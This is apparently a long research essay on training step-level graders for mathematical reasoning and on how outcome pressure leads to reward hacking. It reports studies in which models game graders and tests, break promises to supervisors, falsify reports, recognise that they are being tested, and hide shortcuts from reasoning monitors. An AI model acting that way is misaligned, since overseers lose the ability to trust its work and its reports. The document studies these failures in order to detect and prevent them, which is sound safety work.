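Consider a grader that outputs only a verdict on a step. Let $p$ be the probability that it gives the labeled verdict, and let $s$ be the number inside the network that sets this probability, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Supervised training raises $\log p$. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for matching the label raises the expected reward, which is $p$ itself. The pressures on $s$ are

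$$\text{supervised: } \frac{d\log p}{ds} = 1-p, \qquad \text{reinforcement: } \frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p).$$

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both push the grader towards the labeled verdict. If the grader gives that verdict only 1% of the time, the supervised pressure is 0.99 and the average reinforcement pressure is about 0.01. Reinforcement learning can reward the labeled verdict only when the grader happens to produce it, whereas supervised training raises that verdict's probability whatever the grader would have produced.

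Supervised and reward-based training also favor different answers when similar steps have conflicting labels. If 70% of the labels are "correct", a supervised grader does best by reporting a probability of 0.7, while a judge trained with rewards does best by always answering "correct". That earns an average reward of 0.7, compared with 0.58 for answering "correct" 70% of the time.

The more important difference for gaming appears when a judge writes an analysis before its verdict. Supervised training teaches the judge to imitate analyses that someone has to supply, while reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the judge's own analyses scored well, including any that did so through a trick nobody had thought of.

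### Graders between the two

Uesato and colleagues trained their step grader with supervised learning. It predicts "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and training compares the prediction with a stored human label. *Math-Shepherd*'s grader learned the same way from stored rollout labels. The STEPWISER and TIPS judges instead learned from judgments they generated during training.

Fine-tuning on judgments filtered for correctness falls between these. It looks supervised, because the judge imitates fixed texts, but the filter has already done some of the work of a reward. Suppose a judge writes many judgments $z$ of one step, drawn from its current distribution $\pi$, and a program keeps those whose verdict matches the label. If $P$ is the probability that a judgment passes the filter, the average update from imitating the kept ones is

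$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(z) \mid z \text{ passes}\big] = \frac{\nabla P}{P}.$$

The term $\nabla P$ is the reinforcement learning update, the change in the weights that raises the success rate fastest. For each step, the first filtered update therefore points in the same direction as the reinforcement learning update. The only difference is that dividing by $P$ gives more weight to steps that the judge usually gets wrong. This difference disappears if the program keeps every passing judgment, because easy steps then contribute more examples.

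After the first update, the methods diverge because the judge changes while the filtered texts stay the same. Writing and filtering a new batch makes them match again. Uesato and colleagues trained their policies by repeating this process and called it reinforcement learning. They say that imitating reasoning filtered by outcomes "blurs together" with reinforcement learning, and that how a model turns out depends on the whole procedure that supplied its data.

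The formula assumes that the judge wrote the judgments itself. If another model wrote them, the filter selects among that model's habits, and the judge may learn tricks it would never have found alone.

### What training-gaming requires

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether a model might perform well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He gives three conditions. The model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must care about consequences beyond the *episode*, the period over which training pushes it to optimize. It must also expect that scoring well now will give it or other AIs more power, which will help it achieve what it cares about.

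Training-gaming requires less than scheming. The model still needs to understand its training and have some goal that a good score serves, but that goal can be the score itself. A grader could therefore game its training without any plans for the future.

Carlsmith contrasts both kinds of training-gamer with a *training saint*, a model that directly pursues whatever its training rewards. A training saint trained on rollout labels would approve the claim that there are 2 days in a day, so passing harmless errors isn't evidence that a grader is gaming its training.

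Carlsmith's argument concerns models that make and carry out plans based on their understanding of the world, and a small classifier that outputs a plus or a minus sign may not plan at all. He expects advanced AIs to understand their situation by default if they do real-world tasks while connected to the internet, because that understanding helps with the tasks and the information is easy to find. A step grader reads isolated solutions, and knowing that it is in training would seldom help it spot an algebra mistake. A large generative judge could more plausibly game its training, because it can reason in writing about how its verdict will be scored, and the general model it was built from may have been trained on text about step graders.

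If a judge did game its training, the harm would probably come later, when it scores new, unlabeled solutions and detects that its verdicts aren't being checked.

### What fixed labels prevent

A grader trained on fixed labels can't discover exploits by trial and error. Suppose a judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a trick that fools the program scoring its analysis. If it writes 300,000 judgments during reinforcement learning, it will try the trick about 300 times, and each success makes the next attempt more likely. Supervised training reinforces the trick only if it already appears in the texts the judge learns to imitate. A classifier that outputs one number has even fewer ways to game its training, because it writes no analysis that it could pad or repeat.

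A grader also can't change a step's label that someone recorded before training began, however persuasive the grader is. By contrast, the judges that Wang and colleagues trained could raise their bonus by confusing the model that compared their criticisms with human ones.

Training a classifier on a fixed, shuffled dataset also keeps the episode short. Each prediction affects only its own loss, not which example comes next, so the grader gains nothing from accepting a worse score now for a better one later. Uesato and colleagues similarly treated each step as a separate episode when training one of their policies. The policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the step grader selected the best, and the policy learned to imitate the selections.

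Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that training would turn an ordinary grader into a schemer. Training makes tiny changes to a model's weights, each of which has to improve the score. A half-formed goal of gaining power might not improve it, particularly in a grader that already predicts its labels well by checking the steps. He considers this a serious objection to the idea that training creates such goals because they motivate good performance, but not a decisive one.

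### What fixed labels leave open

A low loss shows only that the grader's outputs match the labels. A grader that rejects a step because it is false can have the same loss as one that rejects it to match the expected label, just as the direct translator and the human simulator can have the same loss. Both graders can also get the same reward in reinforcement learning, even when the reward is accurate.

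Fixed labels are also weak protection if the starting model already seeks reward. Developers often start from a language model that has already been through reinforcement learning. If that model has learned to do whatever it expects to score well, supervised training teaches it that matching the labels scores well, but may not remove its tendency to pursue a high score. How likely this is depends on how common reward-seeking is among starting models.

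Finally, some labels aren't fixed for long. OpenAI repeatedly retrained its grader while collecting PRM800K, and the grader's scores helped decide which solutions people labeled next. In one set of experiments, Uesato and colleagues retrained their outcome grader after every round. The grader chose solutions for the policy to imitate, the changed policy wrote new solutions, and the grader then learned from those. Its scores affected which examples it would later see, although the labels still came from checking final answers. (In their other experiments they kept the grader fixed, because retraining had made no significant difference in early tests.)

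Xie and colleagues' denoising method goes further by replacing some of the labels with the grader's scores. If the grader gives a step 0.95 and the label is 0, its loss on that step is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Replacing the label with 0.95 reduces the loss for the same prediction to about 0.2, so a confident mistake can lower the grader's loss in the next round.

In each round, ordinary gradient updates treat the current labels as given, so they don't reward the grader for early scores that lower its loss later. The loop from the grader's scores to its later training data matters mainly if the grader already understands the procedure and cares about its future loss. But Carlsmith warns against assuming that training optimizes only over the unit that developers call an episode. He cites 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues, in which a supposedly short-sighted version of Q-learning, a standard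 reinforcement learning method, led very simple agents to optimize across episodes. A developer who retrains a grader on data the grader helped select would have to check that the same thing doesn't happen.

### Measuring reward-seeking in policies

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves like one whose goal is to do the task, as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguish the two by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. They tested only policies, and the "grader" in their experiments is whatever scores those policies.

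Their method uses *synthetic documents*: invented news articles, memos, papers and the like, written as though some claim were true. Training on thousands of these can implant the claim as a belief. For example, the researchers train one copy of a model on documents that describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. They train another copy on documents that swap the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

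$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers comprehensions}) - R(\text{grader prefers loops}),$$

where $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A model that follows the grader over the users has a large positive gap. The documents never describe an AI model acting on these preferences, so there is no behaviour for the model to copy.

The opposing preference is essential. Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about one party at a time and found roughly the same shift whichever party the documents described. This happened because the models inferred one party's preference from the other's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an EU law favored comprehensions and concluded in its reasoning that the leadership must agree with the law.

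The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, all from reinforcement learning for capabilities, before safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gaps changed little.

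Other tests set honesty against finishing a task. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then can't finish its work without it. After reading that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Results were similar in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

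The most relevant result for supervised training comes from a model that Højmark and colleagues built to check their method. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to act on behalf of a grader in a workspace whose documents contained conflicting preferences. They kept only the runs in which it did what the grader preferred, had it rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing the grader were its own goal, and trained it to imitate the results, without any reinforcement learning. The table compares this model with two that another group, Redwood Research, had trained by reinforcement learning to hack coding tests.

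| Model | Gap in favor of the grader over users |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | 29 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, supervised training to please the grader | 81 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, reinforcement learning with hacking | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, unmodified | 0 points |
| Kimi K2.5, reinforcement learning with hacking | 7 points |

Supervised training on selected examples produced about as large a gap as reinforcement learning did. But the examples were chosen to produce that gap, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that such a small amount of training teaches surface patterns more than deep preferences. The first row matters more for ordinary graders because the released model already favored the grader somewhat. A developer who builds a step grader from an existing model therefore can't assume that it starts without this preference.

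The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so finding no gap in a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason to doubt how deep such beliefs go. It trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests to induce hacking. Despite the documents, the hacking led to wider misbehaviour. But beliefs with little influence would more naturally shrink the gaps in the o3 experiments than create them. They could explain the upward trend only if later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, an explanation that Højmark and colleagues examined and found inadequate.

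A toy environment gives more direct evidence about the same o3 checkpoints. In one test, the user asks for an odd number, but metadata shows that an automatic grader rewards even ones. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late checkpoint ignored the user to satisfy the grader. In repeated tests of this kind, it followed the metadata more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, which had also received safety training. The late checkpoint sometimes did so even when the prompt said that people would read its reasoning, and in some cases it dismissed this warning as a bluff. The released model's lower rate could mean that safety training changed its goals, or that it had learned to recognize such tests.

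### Hacking learned from examples

Training a model to imitate good answers can also teach it to hack, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They had a model solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every response whose final answer was a hack, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. The model hacked more afterwards, even on problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

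The reasoning that came with the honest answers seems to explain this. Half of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was incorrect. Many others showed no obvious sign of gaming the tests. The filter had checked only the answers, so training also reinforced the model's way of thinking about the task.

Fine-tuning a judge on judgments with correct verdicts has the same weakness. Suppose an analysis reads, "This step contains a slip, but steps that reach the right answer usually get a positive label, so I will approve it." If the label is positive, the verdict is right and the filter keeps the analysis. The judge learns to guess labels even though every verdict in its training data is correct. A classifier trained on the same label would also learn to approve the step, but without imitating a reason for doing so.

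Better filters can remove some of this. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) studies policies trained on problems containing a loophole. On one set of math problems, the loophole reduced true accuracy to 5.7%, compared with 48.4% for a model trained on clean problems. The researchers then stopped training before hacking took over, filtered the policy's reasoning traces, and fine-tuned a model on the ones they kept. Of the traces their filter kept, 88% passed tests designed to separate real reasoning from hacking, compared with 71% for another filter, TRACE. The fine-tuned model recovered much of the lost accuracy but stayed below the model trained on clean problems.

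A habit that a policy learns from examples can also stay hidden until later training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking develops, a policy first imitated filtered solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed all hacks from the examples and left the reinforcement learning unchanged, hacking stayed near zero throughout. Some judges are trained in the same two stages, so a developer who checks a judge only after the supervised stage could miss a habit that reinforcement learning later amplifies.

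However, examples of hacking don't always teach a model to hack. Anthropic describes a model that did not learn to hack from demonstrations of test hacking in which the prompts asked for the hacks. One explanation for this result and the one with honest answers is that a model learns whatever the prompt doesn't explain. A model can produce a requested hack just by following the prompt, but if the examples show a model thinking about exploiting tests without being told to, training has to instill that habit. This suggests that a judge's training data should either keep the instruction to predict the label with any analyses written under it, or leave those analyses out.

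### Testing a step grader for reward-seeking

All of these measurements of reward-seeking and hacking come from policies, mostly ones that write code. Step graders may be less prone to both, since most have had less reinforcement learning than o3 and their inputs contain fewer clues about how they are scored. But predicting a label is very close to a step grader's job, whereas a policy can write a program without thinking about its grader. A step grader might therefore shift easily from judging whether a step is right to predicting how it will be labeled.

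Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to find out. They could train one copy of a judge on documents saying that its trainers give a passing label to any step that leads to the right answer, while its developers want every false step rejected. They would train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences. Both copies would then grade harmless false steps, such as Tyrion's second line. If the first copy approved 60% of them and the second 20%, the 40-point gap would measure how far the judge follows its labels over its developers' wishes.

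The test needs no written reasoning, so it would also work on a classifier if training on the documents didn't spoil the classifier's ability to grade. Not relying on written reasoning is an advantage because a model can think about its grader without writing anything down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

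Researchers could test what supervised training contributes by training three graders from the same starting model with the same labels: a classifier, a judge fine-tuned on filtered judgments, and a judge trained by online reinforcement learning. They would also measure the gap in the starting model. If the classifier's gap stayed at the starting level while the reinforcement learning judge's grew, fixed labels would have prevented new reward-seeking without removing any the starting model already had.

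## How can outcome pressure return after the grader is trained?

Even if a developer trains a step grader only on labels from people who never saw an answer key, final answers can still influence training afterwards. The developer may choose between several graders by how often each one picks a right answer, add answer checks to the reward once the policy starts exploiting the grader, or keep retraining the grader on whether the policy's newest solutions reach the right answer.

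### Choosing a grader by the answers it picks

The most common test for a trained grader is *best-of-N*. A policy writes N solutions to each problem, the grader picks the one it scores highest, and a program counts how often that solution has the right final answer. The test takes little human effort because nobody has to read the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on seven collections of problems, with eight solutions per problem. The grader trained on rollout labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. A developer who relied on this test would have kept the first grader, although the second was much better at finding errors.

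One point is a small difference, and over two thirds of it comes from a single collection, Minerva Math. Another grader, trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels, scored only 64.3%, so rollout labels don't always win. Taking the most common of the eight answers beat all three graders, with 66.2%. More seriously, the test barely separates graders that do very different things. A 72-billion-parameter outcome grader from the Qwen team picked a right answer 68.9% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' step grader of the same size did so 69.3%. On ProcessBench, where the team had the outcome grader score each solution step by step, its F1 score was 38.9 and the step grader's was 78.3.

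Best-of-N can also penalize a grader for correctly rejecting a false step. Suppose only one of eight solutions reaches the right answer, but through a false step, such as the claim that there are 2 days in a day. A grader that relies on the answer picks this solution and gets credit, while a grader that rejects the step picks one of the other seven and gets none. On hard problems, right answers with false steps are common enough for this to matter.

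Selection is a weaker source of outcome pressure than training. Choosing one of 16 graders can convey at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits about final answers, while a training set can contain hundreds of thousands of outcome labels. Selection can't add anything that none of the candidates had learned. But if some candidates already lean towards grading steps by the final answer, four bits are enough to pick the one that leans furthest.

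### Scores that depend on the last step

Developers usually score a solution by taking its lowest step score or by multiplying all its step scores, so the lowest score largely decides where the solution ranks. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for four public graders, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for Zhang and colleagues' own two graders. The final step usually contains the answer, so the public graders' rankings depended heavily on the answer and less on the reasoning before it. Zhang and colleagues call this a shift from process to outcome and attribute it to developers tuning their graders for best-of-N.

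Training could also cause this pattern. Three of the four graders learned from final results, one through rollout labels and two through outcome labels. A solution that ends in a wrong answer usually has some chance of recovery until its last step, where its value falls to 0. A perfect value function would therefore put its lowest score on the last step of nearly every wrong solution, even if no developer had run a best-of-N test. To show that selection causes the shift, researchers would have to train several graders on the same step labels, select some by best-of-N and others by error-finding, and compare where the lowest scores fall.

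Best-of-N more clearly affects how step scores are combined. With graders trained on rollout labels, Zhang and colleagues picked more correct answers by using only the last step's score than by using the lowest score or the product. With graders trained on labels from people or a language model, the opposite was true. A developer who tunes the rule on best-of-N will therefore use only the last score from a rollout-trained grader, which turns it into an outcome grader. Zhang and colleagues note that this departs from a step grader's purpose.

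Some researchers recommend more testing of this kind. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warns that a grader's accuracy on labeled examples may not predict how useful it is, and suggests tests closer to the intended use, such as best-of-N. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge step graders by their effect on the policies that learn from them. Results in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* support this, since two graders that were almost equally good at picking solutions had very different effects on policies. But if the developer measures those policies by their right answers, the choice of grader again depends on final answers. Having people check the reasoning in the policies' right-answer solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did, would avoid this but cost much more.

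### What policies do to a fixed grader

Training a policy on a fixed grader's scores pushes the policy toward whatever the grader overrates. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens and how to delay it. Their 7-billion-parameter grader, trained on PRM800K's human labels, averaged an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than the grader Zhang and colleagues trained on the same dataset. They then used it to train three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems.

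Training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy collapsed after 25 updates under the standard method, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. By update 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 to around 30. It had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out, because the grader scored planning steps highly and solution steps could contain mistakes.

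Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. A small change to the scores is enough to implement this:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i .$$

Here $r_i$ is the grader's score for step $i$, and $T$ is a constant that Cheng and colleagues set to 0.1. The fraction gives low scores more weight, and as $T$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the lowest score. Existing training code can then add up the new scores as before. The made-up solution below has two planning steps, followed by a wrong calculation and a conclusion.

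| | Grader's score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Conclusion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The sum rewards the planning steps even though the solution fails, and it grows with every safe step the policy adds. The minimum does neither. Training with the minimum stayed stable for 200 updates and needed about 30% as many updates as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on a set of MATH problems.

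But scoring a solution by its lowest step score still rewards a policy for writing very little. If the policy in the example stopped after its two planning steps, its lowest score would be 0.8, higher than the lowest score of many complete and correct solutions. At update 270, the grader's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the policy had begun to write irrelevant or empty responses. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used only the grader's scores, and concluded that it is inevitable with such graders.

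One possible explanation for the empty responses is that the grader scores each step without seeing what follows, so it can't tell when a harmless opening is the whole response. This is probably only part of the cause, because in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, changing only the labels replaced the empty responses with a different exploit.

The training algorithm can also cause failures. In one version, Cheng and colleagues compared each response with the average score per step from other responses to the same problem. When two responses had equal total scores, this penalized the one with more steps more heavily. The policy learned to put everything into a single step, which left no separate steps to grade. Averaging over tokens instead avoided this.

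Policies can also exploit a grader that learned from outcomes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a grader trained on 10,000 rollouts to predict how well an agent's actions would turn out. As the agent trained on the grader's scores, the scores kept rising, but the rate of actual success peaked and then fell. According to the paper, the likely causes were that the agent had drifted too far from the behavior on which the grader was trained and that the grader had seen too few rollouts. Developers find this problem by checking whether the agent actually succeeds.

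### Repairing the reward with known answers

To remedy this, Cheng and colleagues gave the policy a reward of 1 for each right answer on about 800 problems, a tenth of the total, in addition to the grader's scores. On the other 7,200 or so, the policy still received only the grader's scores. Training stayed stable, and the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy reached the best average on the five benchmarks, 53.3, compared with 48.3 for training on final answers alone.

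Almost all of the improvement over training on the grader alone came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Average accuracy on the other four rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%, so the stability is better evidence for the remedy than the higher average. The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the grader-only policy, but its five printed scores average 48.3%, the same as for training on final answers.

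The remedy changes the policy's incentive without changing the grader's labels or weights. On a problem with a known answer, a solution like Tyrion's now earns the reward for a correct answer but still gets a low score for its false step. A sound solution with the right answer earns both rewards, so the policy still has an incentive to reason well. An empty response, which the grader might overrate, doesn't earn the reward for the answer. The outcome pressure in this experiment was modest and mainly ruled out responses that didn't attempt the problem.

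Answer checks didn't always prevent collapse, however. When Cheng and colleagues combined them with the summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. In another run with the minimum, they doubled the weight of the grader's scores, and training collapsed at update 365. Long, highly repetitive responses with right answers had first appeared four updates earlier. These responses passed both the answer check and the grader, whose training data contained nothing similar. The researchers tried giving no reward for responses that a program flagged as repetitive, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

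Final answers also influenced the runs that used only the grader's scores. The researchers saved each policy every 50 updates and reported benchmark scores for the best saved version. This hides any later collapse, and it means they effectively used correct answers to choose when training ended. A developer without known answers would have to choose a stopping point some other way.

### Why DeepSeek did without step graders

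The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried step graders while building its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since labels from models may be poor and labels from people don't scale. Third, using a model as the grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. The paper concludes that step graders are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation.

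DeepSeek relied mainly on rules that check answers. It also found that language models judge well when they only compare an answer with a known one, at least when the answer is short and well defined. Open-ended writing has no such answer, and the policy exploited the general reward model that DeepSeek trained for helpfulness. In one run, the reward model's scores rose while the policy got worse at programming contests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards in the stage that taught reasoning and added learned preference rewards in a later stage.

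The paper gives no figures for its trials with step graders and says that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. Cheng and colleagues' results support the paper's point about exploitation, but they also show that changing how the policy receives credit can delay exploitation by hundreds of updates. Liu and colleagues reach a similar view from the wider literature, finding that step graders often beat outcome graders at selecting and searching, but that outcome rewards can work better in online training. They suggest that step scores may be noisier because there are too few step labels.

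Outcome pressure returns most completely when a developer who wants sound reasoning gives up step graders. The policy can no longer exploit a grader's mistakes about steps, but it is also not penalized for a false step that leaves the answer right.

### Retraining the grader as the policy changes

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) argues that optimizing against a static reward model, or grader, eventually leads to over-optimization or reward hacking, because the policy's output drifts away from the grader's training data. The obvious response is to keep training the grader on the policy's new output, as the paper's system, PRIME, does.

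Labels for the new solutions are hard to get. Each update in Cheng and colleagues' experiments used 512 solutions. At that rate, PRM800K's 75,000 solutions would last for fewer than 150 updates, and people would have to label each batch before training could continue. A program can check 512 final answers almost at once. PRIME therefore uses outcome labels for the policy's latest solutions to update an implicit step grader, whose step rewards add up to an outcome grade.

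Cui and colleagues report that the PRIME policy improved by an average of 15.1% on several reasoning benchmarks over the fine-tuned model it started from. It also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned mathematics model of the same size on seven benchmarks, with a tenth of the training data. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the step rewards. On the five benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, the PRIME policy averaged 48.9, and the policy they trained only on final answers averaged 48.3. The two policies had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of PRIME's gain could have come from checking final answers.

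To see what such updates would do to a grader with clean labels, suppose that people marked a certain kind of false step wrong every time, and that 90% of the new solutions containing it reach the right answer. Suppose also that the developer gives every step in a new solution its outcome label and pools these with the old marks. With $n_h$ human marks and $n_o$ outcome labels for this kind of step, the score that minimizes the usual training loss is

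$$\frac{0.9\, n_o}{n_h + n_o}.$$

The grader starts to pass the false step when the step's score exceeds 0.5, which happens once there are more than 1.25 outcome labels for every human mark. If the developer trains only on the new solutions, the score drifts towards 0.9. The updates make the grader better at predicting final answers and harder to exploit with responses that don't solve the problem, but they also gradually train it to pass errors that don't change the answer.

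The policy's behavior can speed this up. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy and its evaluator often settle on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other. In a loop like PRIME's, false steps that leave the answer right are an obvious candidate. The answer check never penalizes these steps, so it doesn't train the grader to reject them or the policy to stop writing them. The survey's claim about shared blind spots is part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking. To confirm it, an experiment would have to track the share of right-answer solutions with false steps over a long run.

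Outcome pressure returns through retraining because final answers are the cheapest source of new labels, and longer training runs need more of them. Other sources are possible. OpenAI used new labels from people when it retrained its grader for PRM800K. A language model could also label the new solutions, but it would pass on its own mistakes.

### Keeping graders away from written reasoning

Some developers reward results and leave the policy's reasoning ungraded because they worry that grading it would train the policy to write reasoning that looks good. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains this practice in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, about an attempt with OpenAI to train covert behavior, such as strategic lying, out of the models o3 and o4-mini.

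In the first stage of training, the models were shown rules against deception while they worked on tasks. The researchers kept the runs in which both the actions and the reasoning were good, then trained the models to imitate those runs without seeing the rules. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the models only for their actions. Hobbhahn says the researchers wanted to put as little pressure on the reasoning as possible, because otherwise a model might learn to trick the grader. He concedes that the first stage did put some pressure on the reasoning, since the researchers selected runs partly by it.

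Elsewhere in the talk, Hobbhahn argues more generally that if cheating is the best way to earn the reward for a task, and a developer adds a second grader that penalizes cheating, a model under enough pressure will learn to cheat in ways the second grader doesn't detect. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 60% of the time, a forbidden shortcut always passes, and a reasoning grader subtracts 0.8 whenever the policy's reasoning mentions the shortcut.

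| | Average reward, actions only | Average reward, actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

The shortcut earns the most under either reward. The reasoning grader only rewards the policy for not mentioning it, so people who read the reasoning are no longer warned. If the grader could recognize the shortcut in the program itself, the last row would also fall to 0.2 and the honest attempt would earn the most. Whether a grader does more good than harm therefore depends on whether it can find faults in the work itself, however the policy describes it.

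This makes step grading easier to defend for written mathematics than for a model's private thinking. A proof consists of its steps, and rewording a false equation doesn't make it true. A thought such as "the tests only check two cases" is evidence about the policy, but a policy can omit it and still act the same way. A developer could grade only the solution that a model presents, and not the thinking before it. However, the same network produces both, so what it learns from having its solutions graded may also change its thinking.

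In Hobbhahn's project, the ungraded reasoning was useful as evidence. Six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every action that looked covert, and counted only cases where the model had clearly stated its intention. By this count, the training reduced covert actions across 26 test environments from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The reasoning also raised doubts about these figures. After training, both models wrote more often that their alignment was probably being tested, in about 5% of cases. When the researchers removed these remarks and let the model continue, it misbehaved more often.

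However, leaving reasoning ungraded doesn't keep it readable. Even before this training, o3's reasoning contained strings of odd words that the researchers couldn't interpret, the longest about the length of *Macbeth*. Hobbhahn guesses that reinforcement learning with a penalty for length had compressed the reasoning. Leaving reasoning ungraded also doesn't relieve the pressure to get results. In a separate OpenAI model, which had no safety training, remarks about being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a long reinforcement learning run. In some environments, the late version of that model searched the files for a grader before looking at the task.

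## Can formal proof checkers supply the step labels?

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the assumptions and the steps before it. Lean and Isabelle check proofs written in a formal language that resembles program code. Z3 is a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Programmers wrote the rules into these tools and didn't train them on final answers, human marks or a model's verdicts, so the tools have no training signal to pass on to a grader.

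*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, and the question is whether C follows. A solution first concludes B from A and "A implies B", then concludes C from B and "A implies B". To test each step, a program gives Z3 the premises the step cites and the negation of its conclusion. If these can't all be true together, the step is valid. The first step passes, but the second fails because it cites "A implies B" when it needs "B implies C". The solution therefore reaches the right answer through an invalid step, as Tyrion's does, and Z3 rejects that step without using the answer. A rollout label would probably have passed it.

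### Training on formal steps

Kamoi and colleagues built a training set of 40,000 formal steps, half of them wrong. Two small language models wrote solutions to logic puzzles, and Z3 checked the solutions. One of the models also wrote formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems, and Isabelle checked the proofs.

Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To check each step separately, the researchers replaced the proof of every other step with *sorry*, a placeholder that Isabelle accepts without proof. A step that follows logically from an earlier mistake therefore counts as correct. This method also misses some errors that lie between steps. For example, an argument that assumes its own conclusion and then declares it proved can pass every separate check. The researchers left out logic puzzles with temporary assumptions to keep the checking simple.

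The graders learned only from formal text, but the tests used ordinary language. On ProcessBench, the chance that a grader scores a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. When the graders picked from seven solutions to mathematics problems, both gained less than 2 points. On three kinds of puzzle unlike the training tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects, the share of correct picks rose from 74.0% to 80.0% for the Llama grader but only from 69.7% to 70.7% for the Qwen grader.

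The trained grader also inherited the checker's strictness. One solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44, and the trained grader gave that step 0.68, while the untrained model had given it 1.00.

### How LeanPRM labels ordinary proofs

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label proofs written in ordinary language. For each of about 17,800 theorem statements already available in Lean, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, pairing every sentence of prose with the Lean line that carries it out. The model had one attempt, without feedback from Lean, because the researchers wanted genuine mistakes to label and the model would have repaired them if it had seen error messages.

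Because each sentence has its own Lean line, a failure can be traced to one sentence. A second model call uses the error message to diagnose the failure. If only the syntax is wrong, the model may patch the line once, and the patch is accepted only if the proof then passes. If the mathematics is wrong, the model assigns an error type. The model also discards proofs in which the prose and the Lean code describe different mathematics. Steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect".

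Six of the ten error types concern mathematics: unjustified assumptions, invalid bounds in inequalities, wrong examples or constructions, missing cases, false algebraic identities, and mistakes about divisibility. The other four are problems with the Lean code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction.

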